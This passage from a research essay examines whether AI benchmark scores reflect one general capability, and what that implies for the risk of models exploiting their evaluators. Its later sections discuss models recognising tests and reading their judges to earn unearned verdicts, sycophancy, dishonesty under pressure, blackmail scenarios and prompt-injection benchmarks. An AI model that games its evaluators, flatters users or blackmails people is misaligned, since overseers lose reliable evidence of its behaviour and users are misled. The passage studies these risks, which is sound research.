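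A borderline result in a table with many filled-in gaps could easily be due to chance. Filling the gaps might even have helped produce it, because the models most similar to a Claude model are often other Claude models, and copying scores between them would make the family look more distinctive than it is. But Ho and colleagues found something similar without filling any gaps, by comparing actual scores with the index's predictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software bugs. On GeoBench, where models guess the location of a photograph, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

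The pattern has also lasted. Epoch AI now calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, these keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimate each model's ability using only one subject's benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that in most generations, Claude models have scored higher in software engineering than on the general index, and lower in mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing, as it was less than a point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. But Claude still had an advantage in software engineering in the autumn 2026 scores reported in Epoch AI's *AI in math*. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering to 164 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, even though Astra led the general index by 166 to 164.

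So the second component is probably real but small. A three-point gap is minor next to the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which came out about a year apart.

### Why only half the variance?

The first component explained between 58% and 85% of the variance in the older leaderboard studies, so Burnham's figure of about half looks low. The choice of benchmarks seems to explain much of the difference. Epoch's correlation analysis used the 15 benchmarks with the most models in common. If their mean correlation is close to their median of 0.73, the formula used for the leaderboards gives a first component that explains at least 75% of the variance, near the middle of the older range. Burnham's table also included computer use, video and physical prediction, most of which had small weights in the first component.

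His filter also matters, because a model with eight or more scores on benchmarks created since 2023 is likely to be recent and fairly strong. Comparing only models of similar ability lowers correlations (an effect called range restriction), because it removes the large differences that show up on every test and leaves the noise. The hardest benchmarks can lower correlations further, since most models score near zero on them and a few lucky answers can change the ranking.

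The data are also messier than a leaderboard's, because many of Epoch's scores come from outside sources that tested different models with different software around them. The filled-in scores could make the table look either more or less one-dimensional than it really is. Filling a gap with the average score of five similar models smooths out a model's peculiarities, which makes the table look more one-dimensional. But if only a few models were tested on a benchmark, the same few scores fill most of its column, which can hide its real relationship with the other benchmarks. This may be one reason the computer-use benchmarks had small weights.

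### Deep or contingent

Burnham then asks the broader question of why one dimension captures so much of the variation in benchmark scores. He describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes completely different work. Developers pay to improve all of them because customers want a model that can do everything.

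Benchmark tables look much the same in both cases. Suppose that every skill has to be trained separately, and that a model's level in each skill is the developer's overall effort plus some luck specific to that skill. If the variance of effort across models is three times the variance of luck, any two skills will correlate at 3 / (3 + 1), or 0.75. This is almost exactly the median correlation Epoch found, even though nothing inside these hypothetical models connects the skills. Thomson's dice produced a general factor from overlapping ingredients, but differences in developers' overall effort, such as their budgets, can produce one without any overlap.

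The best historical argument for the deep reading is the rise of language models. Developers trained them to predict the next piece of text on largely unsorted web pages, without funding work on each skill separately, and the models overtook systems that specialists had built for particular language tasks.

More recently, Ho and colleagues divided benchmarks from 2024 onwards into those that at least one major developer had reported in its own publications and those that none had reported. If developers invest in each skill separately, models should look stronger on the reported benchmarks. They did, but only by 0.12 units on the paper's scale, on which the best models gain 0.55 units a year. That gap is less than three months of progress, and random divisions of the benchmarks often gave one as large.

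This is weaker support than it looks. The unreported benchmarks included The Agent Company and GSO, which tests software optimisation, and developers certainly train models for office work and programming even if they never mention those tests. The method would also miss a neglected skill that every model was equally bad at. A benchmark's difficulty is estimated from the models' scores, so a benchmark for that skill would just be rated as harder.

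The strongest argument for the contingent reading is how developers spend their money. They are investing heavily in specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries, which would be odd if one general ability were enough for every task. Burnham concedes that these environments might also improve skills outside their own industry, in which case the spending is consistent with either reading. Claudiness also supports the contingent reading but, he says, not very strongly. Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer tasks, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without extra investment. Another piece of evidence is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program from 2016, which was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else.

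Neither extreme can be quite right. Claude has a profile of its own, which it wouldn't have if the world were purely deep. The world can't be purely contingent either, because training models to predict text also taught them other skills. It is still unclear how far a skill rises when nobody works on it.

### Testing an unusual skill

Burnham suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual that models can't have seen in training, and checking whether scores on it correlate with general capability. If they do, the general factor extends to skills that developers haven't targeted in training. He sees two difficulties. Developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model. People also pay more attention to a new benchmark when the best models fail at it, so the well-known unusual tests may be those that make models look narrow.

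Epoch has since built two benchmarks that come close. One, *Chess Puzzles* (2025), has 100 positions that a program generated and that appear nowhere else, so no model can have memorised the answers. But chess itself is not unusual, and models can learn from centuries of games and commentary.

The other is a better test. Earthborne Rangers is an obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) had models play the game's opening section up to 30 times, with the rulebook and their own notes, and try to complete 21 objectives. An expert human completed 20. The models scored far below that and did not improve with practice. Epoch concluded in July 2026 that AI systems "remain fairly limited by their training distributions", which favours the contingent reading.

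That conclusion was soon out of date. In October, Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported that GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score in over half its attempts. It had found a way to exploit one overpowered card, as the best of Epoch's human players also had, and Epoch banned the card. Models have also begun to benefit from practice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that in one setting Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two.

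These results fit the deep reading better. The model that led the general index also made the biggest jump at a game that developers had little reason to care about. Even in July, newer models made somewhat better first attempts than models from a year earlier, though the difference was within the noise. Epoch now plots scores on the game against the ECI, which is nearly the test that Burnham proposed. But playing the game well requires planning over many turns, and developers do train for that. Because an unfamiliar game can still draw on trained abilities, results from one board game can't establish which reading is correct.

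### Skills that nobody sells

Under the deep reading, all three capability premises of the evaluator-exploitation argument would nearly always hold for a strong enough model, whether or not its developer wanted those skills. Under the contingent reading, a skill that nobody trains or sells need not improve with the others. A model could lead the index and still be poor at noticing that it is being judged, and a developer worried about a skill could choose not to fund its training.

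However, developers have stronger commercial reasons to improve some of the three skills than others. Planning should improve under either reading, because companies sell models that carry out long tasks on a computer, and the benchmarks at the top of the second component measure this. Understanding a judge has some commercial value, since customers want an assistant that can work out what they mean. Hardly anyone would pay extra for a model that can tell a test from real use. If the contingent reading is right, this capability is the most likely to lag behind, but the index can't show whether it does, because none of its benchmarks measures it.

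A developer can also train a skill without meaning to. Training on human ratings, for example, rewards a model for anticipating what raters like. If a model earns more reward by picking up clues about how a task will be graded, training will strengthen that habit too. The contingent reading is therefore reassuring only about skills that training doesn't reward, and there may be far fewer of those than skills that developers don't sell.

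## How much of the general factor is release date and model size

Newer AI models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so any table of scores that covers several years will contain a strong general factor. Similarly, reading and arithmetic correlate strongly among pupils aged five to fifteen because the older ones are better at both. That correlation doesn't show that the best reader in a class of ten-year-olds is also the best at arithmetic.

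Model size has a similar effect, since larger models cost more to train and usually score higher on most benchmarks. If release date and size explained the whole general factor, the skills might have nothing in common except that developers improve all of them over time and with bigger budgets, which is the contingent reading.

### Subtracting the trend

Krakauer collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. By his count, the table has 246 of 546 possible scores, which is 45%, although he gives the share as 42%. Only 19 models have scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which are MMLU, GPQA Diamond, competition mathematics (MATH), school-level word problems (GSM8K) and short programming problems (HumanEval). For these 19 models, the first component explains 90% of the variance.

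To remove the effect of release date, he fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only the residuals, the distances above or below the line. A model with a positive residual scored higher than expected for its release date. The slopes range from 9 points a year on MMLU to 34 on competition mathematics. All ten correlations between the residuals are positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component explains 77% of the variance in the residuals. Parallel analysis still keeps one factor.

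So the general factor is more than a contrast between old models and new ones. But the first component's fall from 90% to 77% of the variance understates the importance of release date, because the 77% is a share of only the variance that date doesn't explain. Date explains between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. If 60% is typical, 40% remains, and the new first component explains 77% of that, or 31% of the original variance. Together, date and the new component explain 91%, almost the same as the original first component, so about two thirds of the general factor is associated with release date.

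The same arithmetic shows that detrending didn't uncover any new skills. About 10% of the original variance lay outside the first component. Detrending left that amount about the same but cut the total variance to about 40% of its original size, so the share outside the first component rose to roughly a quarter.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, ran a larger test with hypotheses and thresholds fixed in advance, using scores that Artificial Analysis published in July 2026. The sample covers 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations of frontier models, where a configuration is a model at one reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work or tasks that require tools. The first principal component explains 79% of the variance, and release date accounts for half of the variation in the main factor.

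Zhu then extracted three factors and measured the first one's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common. Adjusting for release date lowered this share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points, so the adjustment may have made no difference. The measure is also fragile, since using just one setting per model raises the share before adjustment to 90.2% and the drop to 24.1 points. More importantly, parallel analysis kept a single factor before and after the adjustment.

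Zhu withheld each of the four work benchmarks in turn and predicted the models' scores on it. Release timing and scale accounted for 46% of the variance, while the average of each model's other scores accounted for 77%. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, a 2026 study, compared pairs of recent systems. Predicting the better system from scores on other benchmarks was correct 83% of the time, more often than predicting it from release dates.

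The link with date is stronger when the models are more varied. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), another paper by Zhu, reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between release date and a general capability scale across 757 models.

These results don't show that release date is itself a cause. Newer models have better training data and methods and more computing power, so subtracting the trend also removes real progress, as Zhu points out. Subtracting a straight line may also leave some of the trend in place. Krakauer found that the best scores on MMLU and GPQA Diamond followed an S-curve over time. If several benchmarks curve away from their lines in the same years, models from those years will have similar residuals on all of them, and some of the remaining 77% will be trend that the lines missed.

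### Has the factor weakened?

Krakauer called his paper *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* because the first component's share of the variance seemed to rise and then fall. He divided the models into four periods and analysed each separately, using the core benchmarks except GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
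| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He attributes the fall to specialisation. Until early 2024, every developer took much the same approach and trained larger models on more data. Then their approaches began to diverge, and some released models such as OpenAI's o1, which reason at length before answering.

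The last figure provides almost no evidence. With four models, the first component would explain roughly 60% of the variance on average even if the four benchmarks were unrelated. Even with seven models, one in twenty of Krakauer's randomly shuffled tables reached 64%. Some of the benchmarks had also become so easy for the best models that the differences between their scores were mostly noise. Krakauer calls the result for this period suggestive and says it needs more data.

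He does treat the second eigenvalue as important, giving it as 1.88, well above the Kaiser criterion of 1. That figure can't be right, because the eigenvalues of four standardised benchmarks add up to 4 and the first accounts for 64% of that, or 2.56, which leaves only 1.44 for the other three combined. The paper's appendix gives slightly lower second eigenvalues for the two middle periods than the main table does, and the same correction would make this one about 1.41.

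The fall from 92% to 80% is better supported, since both samples are about twice as large. Krakauer found a similar fall, from 92% to 77%, with all five core benchmarks. He argues that release date can't explain it because models hardly improve within a six-month period. But only the later period lasted six months. The earlier one lasted thirteen, and the models in it were very unequal. On Krakauer's scale, which runs from 0 for the weakest of the 19 models to 100 for the strongest, Llama 2 70B Chat is at 0 and GPT-4 is at 58.

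Range restriction can cause a fall like this on its own. Suppose that a benchmark score consists of general ability plus noise, and that the two correlate at *r* across all models. An analyst then looks at a group of more similar models, in which the spread of ability is only a fraction *u* of what it was. The noise stays the same, so the correlation becomes

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

The next table starts with a correlation of 0.9 and shows the effect on the first component. Two benchmarks that depend only on general ability correlate at r′ squared, by the product rule.

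| Spread of ability | Each benchmark's correlation with ability | Correlation between two benchmarks | First component of five benchmarks explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.90 | 0.81 | 85% |
| Halved | 0.72 | 0.52 | 61% |
| Quartered | 0.46 | 0.21 | 37% |

The models in the bottom row are no more specialised than those in the top row. They are just closer together.

By this formula, the average correlation between benchmarks would fall from 0.90 to 0.73 if the spread of ability shrank to 55% of its earlier value. Such a reduction in spread is quite plausible when the window shrinks from thirteen months to six. The samples are also so small that, for a single pair of benchmarks, the drop from 0.90 to 0.73 is less than one standard error.

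Krakauer's other method shows little decline in the first component's share of the variance. He added the models in order of release, recalculating the components each time on the same four benchmarks. The first component's share peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. This method is biased in the opposite direction, because each stronger new model widens the range of ability and the few most recent models have little effect on a dataset made up mostly of earlier ones.

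He also reports that the general factor "rotated" when DeepSeek V3 was added to the sample, meaning that the weights of the five benchmarks changed. The rotation was tiny, at 6.4 degrees. The weights before and after have a cosine similarity of 0.99, and in the full sample all five are still between 0.44 and 0.46.

More recent data are a better test of whether the general factor has been breaking up since late 2024, and they suggest it hasn't. Among Zhu's frontier models from July 2026, the first component explains 79% of the variance in twelve benchmarks. These benchmarks are different and harder, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the fall seems to have come mostly from small samples, old tests and a narrow range of ability.

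### Specialised skills beneath the factor

Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides specialised skills that trade off against one another. He subtracted the first component from the 19 models' scores on the five core benchmarks and correlated what was left. He reasoned that if one factor explained everything, these correlations would be near zero and randomly positive or negative. Seven of the ten were negative, and the average was −0.24.

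The subtraction itself forces the average to be about that low. Because the five weights are nearly equal, the first component is essentially a model's average standardised score. Subtracting it leaves deviations from that average, which always add up to zero, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark must be below it on others.

The exact value is easy to derive. Suppose there are *K* benchmarks, the leftovers on each have variance *v*, and their average correlation is *r*. The variance of their sum is

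Kv + K(K − 1)vr

The sum is zero for every model, so its variance is zero and the average correlation r must equal −1/(K − 1). For five benchmarks, this is −0.25. A table containing only one general ability and random noise would give the same result, so an average of −0.24 is not evidence of trade-offs. Krakauer's expectation of correlations near zero would be correct for factor analysis but not for principal components.

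The variation of the individual correlations around −0.25 can be informative. The residual correlation is +0.59 between competition mathematics and graduate-level science, +0.53 between school arithmetic and programming, and −0.80 between school arithmetic and science. With 19 models, noise alone would rarely produce values above about +0.2 or below about −0.6, so the benchmarks seem to form two pairs, which Krakauer calls reasoning and execution.

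They could equally be called hard and easy. By 2024, good models got most school arithmetic and short programs right but still struggled with competition mathematics and graduate-level science. If scores follow S-curves, as the Epoch Capabilities Index assumes, a single ability can produce this pattern. Weak models fail both kinds of test, mid-level models pass only the easy ones, and strong models pass both. A linear method like principal component analysis can't fully describe such curves with one component, so it adds a second that contrasts easy tests with hard ones.

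Krakauer's detrended scores are evidence against a real trade-off between school arithmetic and science. The two correlate at −0.80 after he subtracts the first component, but at +0.47 after he subtracts the trend with release date. Models that scored higher than expected for their release date in one tended to do so in the other. The negative correlation appears only when scores are measured relative to each model's average, and the residuals from that comparison make up just a tenth of the variance.

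He also points out that, in the four-benchmark analysis, four of the six residual correlations kept the same sign in both middle periods. All four were negative. With four benchmarks, the residual correlations are forced to average −0.33, so most should be negative in any period.

### Parameter count

Kearns (2025), in the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is largely a proxy for model size. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Kearns used 4,395 models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. Their scores came from 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that includes spotting sarcasm, evaluating logical formulas and tracking shuffled objects.

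Size predicts some of these skills much better than others. It accounts for 52% of the variance in a task about humorous names but only 12% in a logic puzzle about liars. When Kearns removed the effect of size from all 19 subtasks, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 (62% of the variance) to 9.34 (49%).

An ordinary factor analysis of the scores found one dominant factor, which explains 72% of the variance that the subtasks share. The logarithm of model size accounts for 47% of the differences between models on this factor. Kearns concludes that the factor is illusory as a capability, and that the same is probably true of the general factor that Ilić and Gignac found.

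His alternative, the "structured capabilities model", puts size into the analysis explicitly. It has two steps:

1. Each of a model's capabilities depends on the logarithm of its parameter count, plus a remainder that size doesn't explain.
2. The capabilities determine the score on each subtask through an S-curve, plus an error specific to that subtask.

The curve has the same shape as the one in the Epoch Capabilities Index, but starts at the score a model would get by guessing, such as 25% on four-option questions. Kearns's software couldn't fit the curve directly, so he transformed the scores to make the relationship a straight line.

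In this model, the dominant factor disappears. The three largest factors have 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The transformation of the scores seems to have caused the split, though Kearns credits the explicit inclusion of size. When he fitted the transformed scores without size, the three largest factors had almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%). The two largest factors may still have a lot in common, since both rise with size.

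Kearns then tested how well each approach could predict an unseen subtask. He fitted the predictions on the lowest-scoring 80% of language models and applied them to the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model and 1.47 for principal components, the method that Ruan and colleagues used. The difference isn't statistically significant, and about 70% of it comes from one of the 19 subtasks.

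The error for predictions from size alone was 3.56, more than twice as large as either. This is evidence against the claim that the extracted capabilities are just proxies for size, because a proxy shouldn't predict much better than the thing it stands for. Size is an important part of the general factor, but models of the same size still differ in ways that carry over from one subtask to another.

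### Computing power

The computing power needed for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text, so parameter count alone doesn't determine it. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how high models can score with a given amount of pre-training computing power. They used thousands of models and six benchmarks, and looked at the 98th percentile instead of the average to capture what a well-made model can achieve.

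They also applied this method to principal components. The first three explain about 95% of the variance, but only the first clearly rises with computing power, while the limits for the second and third are almost flat. More computing power therefore seems to move models along the general factor without much changing their profile of strengths and weaknesses. Those profiles probably depend more on the choice of training data and later training, which would fit the finding that Claude models have kept a recognisable profile for several generations.

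The skill that models of a given size can reach has risen over time, however. Zhang and colleagues estimated the best scores that models with 13 billion parameters could reach at the beginning and end of their data. On the hardest level of competition mathematics, the estimate rose from 3% to 94%. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose only from 15% to 52%. Better training can apparently make a small model excellent at mathematics, but broad knowledge still requires a large one. Someone who wants to keep a dangerous skill out of a system can therefore rely on its small size only if the skill depends on broad knowledge.

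*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) allows for such differences between skills. The framework gives each family of related models its own baseline for every skill, and lets the gains from parameters and training text differ by skill. It described 12 leaderboard benchmarks better than a single law for all skills. This result needn't conflict with the flat second and third components, because two models that use the same computing power can still have different strengths if one has more parameters and the other more training text.

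### Generations and rivals

Whether an analyst should control for release date depends on the question. For the evaluator-exploitation argument, the trend over time may be the most important part of the data. If planning, understanding judges and recognising tests all improve with each generation of models, a system that is good at all three will eventually arrive, even if the skills improve for separate reasons and are unrelated within every generation.

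The detrended correlations are more useful to a developer choosing between current models. They help show whether the best planner is also likely to be the best at reading its judges, or whether the developer could find a strong planner that reads them poorly.

The choice of models matters just as much when researchers test a new skill. If they test only frontier models, they may find a weak correlation with general capability even if the skill depends on it heavily. A true correlation of 0.9 would appear as 0.46 in a group with a quarter of the usual spread in general capability. Researchers who include models from many years will find a strong correlation for almost any skill that improved over that time, whether or not it has anything else in common with other skills.

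## Safety benchmarks scored against the general factor

Researchers also test models for safety, with benchmarks of moral judgement, honesty, flattery, bias and willingness to help with crimes. Some of these are more relevant to the premises of the evaluator-exploitation argument than the batteries described so far, because they measure how a model treats its user or the rules it is supposed to follow.

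*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow the general capability factor. The title is their term for presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, which is easy to do when every bigger model scores higher on the benchmark.

### The method

Ren and colleagues ran 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, school and competition mathematics, medical questions and several tests of common sense. They standardised the scores and extracted the first principal component, which explained 70.8% of the variance. In a separate analysis of 27 base models, the first component explained 78.3%. A model's capability score is its score on this component. For the chat models, these scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest version of Qwen 1.5 to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

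They then ran the same models on each safety benchmark. Where a high score meant worse behaviour, they reversed the scale so that higher always meant safer. They calculated the rank correlation between the safety and capability scores. A negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

For comparison, they note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 0.815. Pairs of their capability benchmarks correlated at 0.675 on average. They call any correlation below 0.40 low, including strongly negative ones. This makes sense for their purpose, because nobody can pass off a bigger model as safer on a test where bigger models do worse. But a correlation of −0.67 predicts one score from the other as well as +0.67 does, so it is not evidence that the two are independent.

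### Moral knowledge and behaviour

These are some of the results for chat models. Ren and colleagues write them as percentages, so 0.822 appears in their paper as 82.2%.

| Benchmark | What counts as a good score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Judging everyday moral situations correctly | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Choosing the true answer over a popular misconception | 0.812 |
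| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite prompts designed to get around refusals | −0.314 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Playing text adventure games without harmful behaviour | −0.499 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |
| WMDP | Getting questions about weapons-related knowledge wrong | −0.886 |

Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS tests moral knowledge, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure propensities, or what a model tends to do. More capable models knew more about what people consider right but behaved worse on the other two tests. They offer this distinction tentatively and warn against relying on it without measuring each new benchmark's correlation with capability. The 26 models they tested have long been superseded. Llama 3 70B, from early 2024, was among the most capable.

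WMDP is a knowledge test with a reversed scale. A model scores well by not knowing things that would help someone make a weapon or attack a computer system. The reversal makes WMDP look like the most extreme case of bad behaviour in the table. When the scale is flipped back, the correlation is +0.886, and WMDP belongs with ETHICS.

The correlations for knowledge are less uniform than they appear from the two headline figures. The five parts of ETHICS have correlations with capability ranging from 0.388 for questions about duties to 0.750 for utilitarian judgements. TruthfulQA's 0.812 is for a multiple-choice version. When the models wrote their own answers and another model judged whether these were true, the correlation was 0.328. But a model can avoid falsehoods by saying nothing useful, and when the score also included how informative the answers were, the correlation rose to 0.729.

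The propensity results are weaker evidence. If the 26 models were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from about −0.75 to −0.13 for MACHIAVELLI and from about −0.84 to −0.37 for sycophancy. The real uncertainty is greater because eight of the models are different sizes of Qwen 1.5. MACHIAVELLI scores also hardly differed between models, and a rank correlation counts small differences as much as large ones.

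Sycophancy has the stronger correlation, and it was almost the same in base models, at −0.656. Those models had no instruction tuning, so instruction tuning can't be the whole explanation. The test may partly measure a skill, because a model must work out which answer a user prefers before it can repeat it. A weak model that misses the clue will appear less sycophantic.

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) reports that, on hard mathematics problems with a wrong hint, GPT-5.1 followed the hint in 8 of 100 cases and the much older GPT-3.5 in none. On easier problems, however, GPT-3.5 was sycophantic in 24–32% of cases. The paper's explanation is that, to follow the hint, a model needs some ability to construct a plausible route from its working to the wrong answer. A sycophancy score can therefore mix the second premise (modelling what the judge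 believes) with the fourth (being disposed to exploit it).

### Later tests of the contrast

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is a larger check, covering 53 models and 48 benchmarks after the exclusion of eight unreliable ones. Capability benchmarks mostly correlated with each other, and so did ethics and capability. Benchmarks of privacy and "unsafe behaviour" had strong negative correlations with capability. The overall findings held for models from before and after October 2024, so the agreement with Ren and colleagues extends to newer models. However, it covers few new tests of behaviour, because the unsafe-behaviour group consists of WMDP and two sets of questions that Ren and colleagues had also used, one of them the sycophancy test.

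Desai and colleagues also found that, among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. ETHICS has fixed answers, like most of the capability benchmarks, so some of its 0.822 may come from the format. The format can't explain the contrast with sycophancy, though, because the sycophancy benchmark also has fixed answers.

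Results from other tests of behaviour vary a lot:

- *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by checking whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but less honest, with a rank correlation of −0.599 between computing power and honesty.
- In *SycoPhantasy* (2026), which tested small models that can interpret images, the larger ones were much less sycophantic. The correlation between size and sycophancy was −0.96, though it comes from only a handful of models.
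- The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' scores on GPQA with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives an R² of 0.097, which means that capability accounts for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes the strength of a system's safeguards mostly to the effort its developer puts into them.

### Two measures of calibration

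A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. This is a basic form of self-knowledge. Ren and colleagues measured it in two ways on MMLU and got very different answers. Calibration correlated with accuracy at 0.955 by the Brier score and at 0.201 by root-mean-square calibration error. (Here they used accuracy on MMLU itself instead of the capability score, and again reversed the scales so that higher meant better.)

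The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities a model gives and what turns out to be true. Ren and colleagues calculate it over all the answer options, but the explanation is easier to follow for the chosen answer alone. Suppose that a model has confidence *c* in a group of answers and that a share *p* of them are right. The error is 1 − *c* for a right answer and *c* for a wrong one, so the average squared error is

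p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is the squared calibration error. The square root of its average over all levels of confidence is the root-mean-square calibration error. The second term, called refinement, doesn't depend on how well confidence matches accuracy. Once a model gets more than half the answers right, this term shrinks as accuracy rises.

Here are three invented models, each with the same confidence in all its answers:

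| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| C | 90% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

A lower Brier score is better. Model B is perfectly calibrated and model C is overconfident, yet C gets a much better score because it answers more questions correctly. A researcher who compared models by Brier score would conclude that self-knowledge follows capability almost perfectly, even though the score mostly measured accuracy.

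The figure of 0.201 is uncertain. On two other sets of questions, the correlation between calibration error and accuracy was 0.479 and 0.386. After Ren and colleagues adjusted each model's confidence with a standard correction, the three figures fell to between −0.08 and 0.31. They say that the choice of dataset and the correction made no significant difference. That is probably true for a sample of 26 models, but it also means that the data can't distinguish no relationship from a moderate one. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) similarly found that larger models among a newer set answered more factual questions correctly but did not consistently hallucinate less.

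### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

The tests in *Safetywashing* mostly consist of questions. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead examined four benchmarks for agents, which take actions with software tools. It tested up to 22 models from nine developers, all released in 2024 or 2025, and built a capability score from MMLU and GPQA.

In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. In InjecAgent and AgentDojo, the model acts as the agent and reads material containing hidden malicious instructions. AgentHarm tests whether a model will carry out harmful multi-step tasks. Eighteen models had scores on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, but only five had scores on AgentDojo.

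R-Judge has the model act as a judge, so it is relevant to the premise about understanding judges. Skill at this task rises with capability. Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on safe records and accuracy on unsafe ones, correlated with MMLU at 0.71. But specificity, the share of safe records that the model labels safe, correlated at only 0.16. A model can get high specificity by calling almost everything safe, so this measure alone doesn't show good judgement.

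R-Judge's official measure, F1, has the opposite weakness. F1 combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. A model that labels every record unsafe gets 1 on the first and 0.527 on the second, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Its F1 is then 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results.

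Wang and colleagues first compared R-Judge with AgentHarm on seven models. Specificity correlated with safety on AgentHarm at −0.64, which suggested that models better at recognising harmless behaviour were more willing to do harm. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about what two unrelated scores would produce. A correlation as strong as −0.64 would turn up about one time in seven. The 18-model result isn't conclusive either, because leaving out one developer at a time gives correlations from −0.22 to +0.39.

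The individual scores show how little the benchmarks agree. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models and the worst specificity on R-Judge. Its AgentHarm score may not reflect a tendency to refuse harmful tasks, because the benchmark counts failed attempts at them as safe.

*PropensityBench* (2025) largely avoids this problem. It gives the model two tools that would each complete its task, one safe and one that the rules clearly forbid. The safe tool always returns an error, while messages increasingly pressure the model to finish. The forbidden tool works and needs no inputs, so even a weak model can use it, and declining to use it is a choice.

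Wang and colleagues decline to infer a general safety factor from their data. They ran a principal component analysis on the three widely used benchmarks plus MMLU and GPQA. The first component explained 48.7% of the variance, but the median correlation between benchmarks was just 0.22. When they used ranks instead of raw scores, the first component's share fell to 40.8%. Its eigenvalue of about 2.04 was then below the parallel analysis threshold of 2.18, so the analysis retained no factors. AgentHarm also loaded on the component with the opposite sign from the other benchmarks, but that changed when they left out Meta's models.

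A modest safety factor could still exist, because 18 models are too few to rule one out. After adjustment for capability, AgentHarm did correlate at 0.72 with a test of closely related behaviour, which measures whether models comply with harmful requests under jailbreaks. A developer that trains a model to refuse harmful requests can apparently expect the refusals to carry over from one such test to another, but it is much less clear whether they carry over to other kinds of safety.

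### Capability and bad behaviour together

Wang and colleagues also compared capability with behaviour in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information. Among the 21 original models with capability scores, more capable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety. With newer models added, for a total of 40, the correlation was −0.16. The intervals for both correlations and for the change between them include zero. On the jailbreak test, more capable models tended to be somewhat safer, with a correlation of 0.34 across 41 models.

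The capability premises and the disposition premise need different treatment. Knowledge of what people approve of and skill at judging an agent's behaviour both rise with general capability. A system could use both to get a good verdict it hadn't earned. Its tendency to do so can't be inferred from a capability score, because tendencies have risen with capability on some tests, fallen on others and shown little relationship on the rest.

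If models behave worse as they become more capable, the fourth premise is more likely to hold in the same systems as the first three. A negative correlation between a safety benchmark and the general factor is therefore evidence against the premises being independent. Sycophancy's correlation of −0.67 is in this dangerous direction.

The size of the effect depends heavily on which correlation one uses. If capability and safety both follow a bell curve and correlate at −*r*, the chance that a model in the more capable half is also in the less safe half is

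1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

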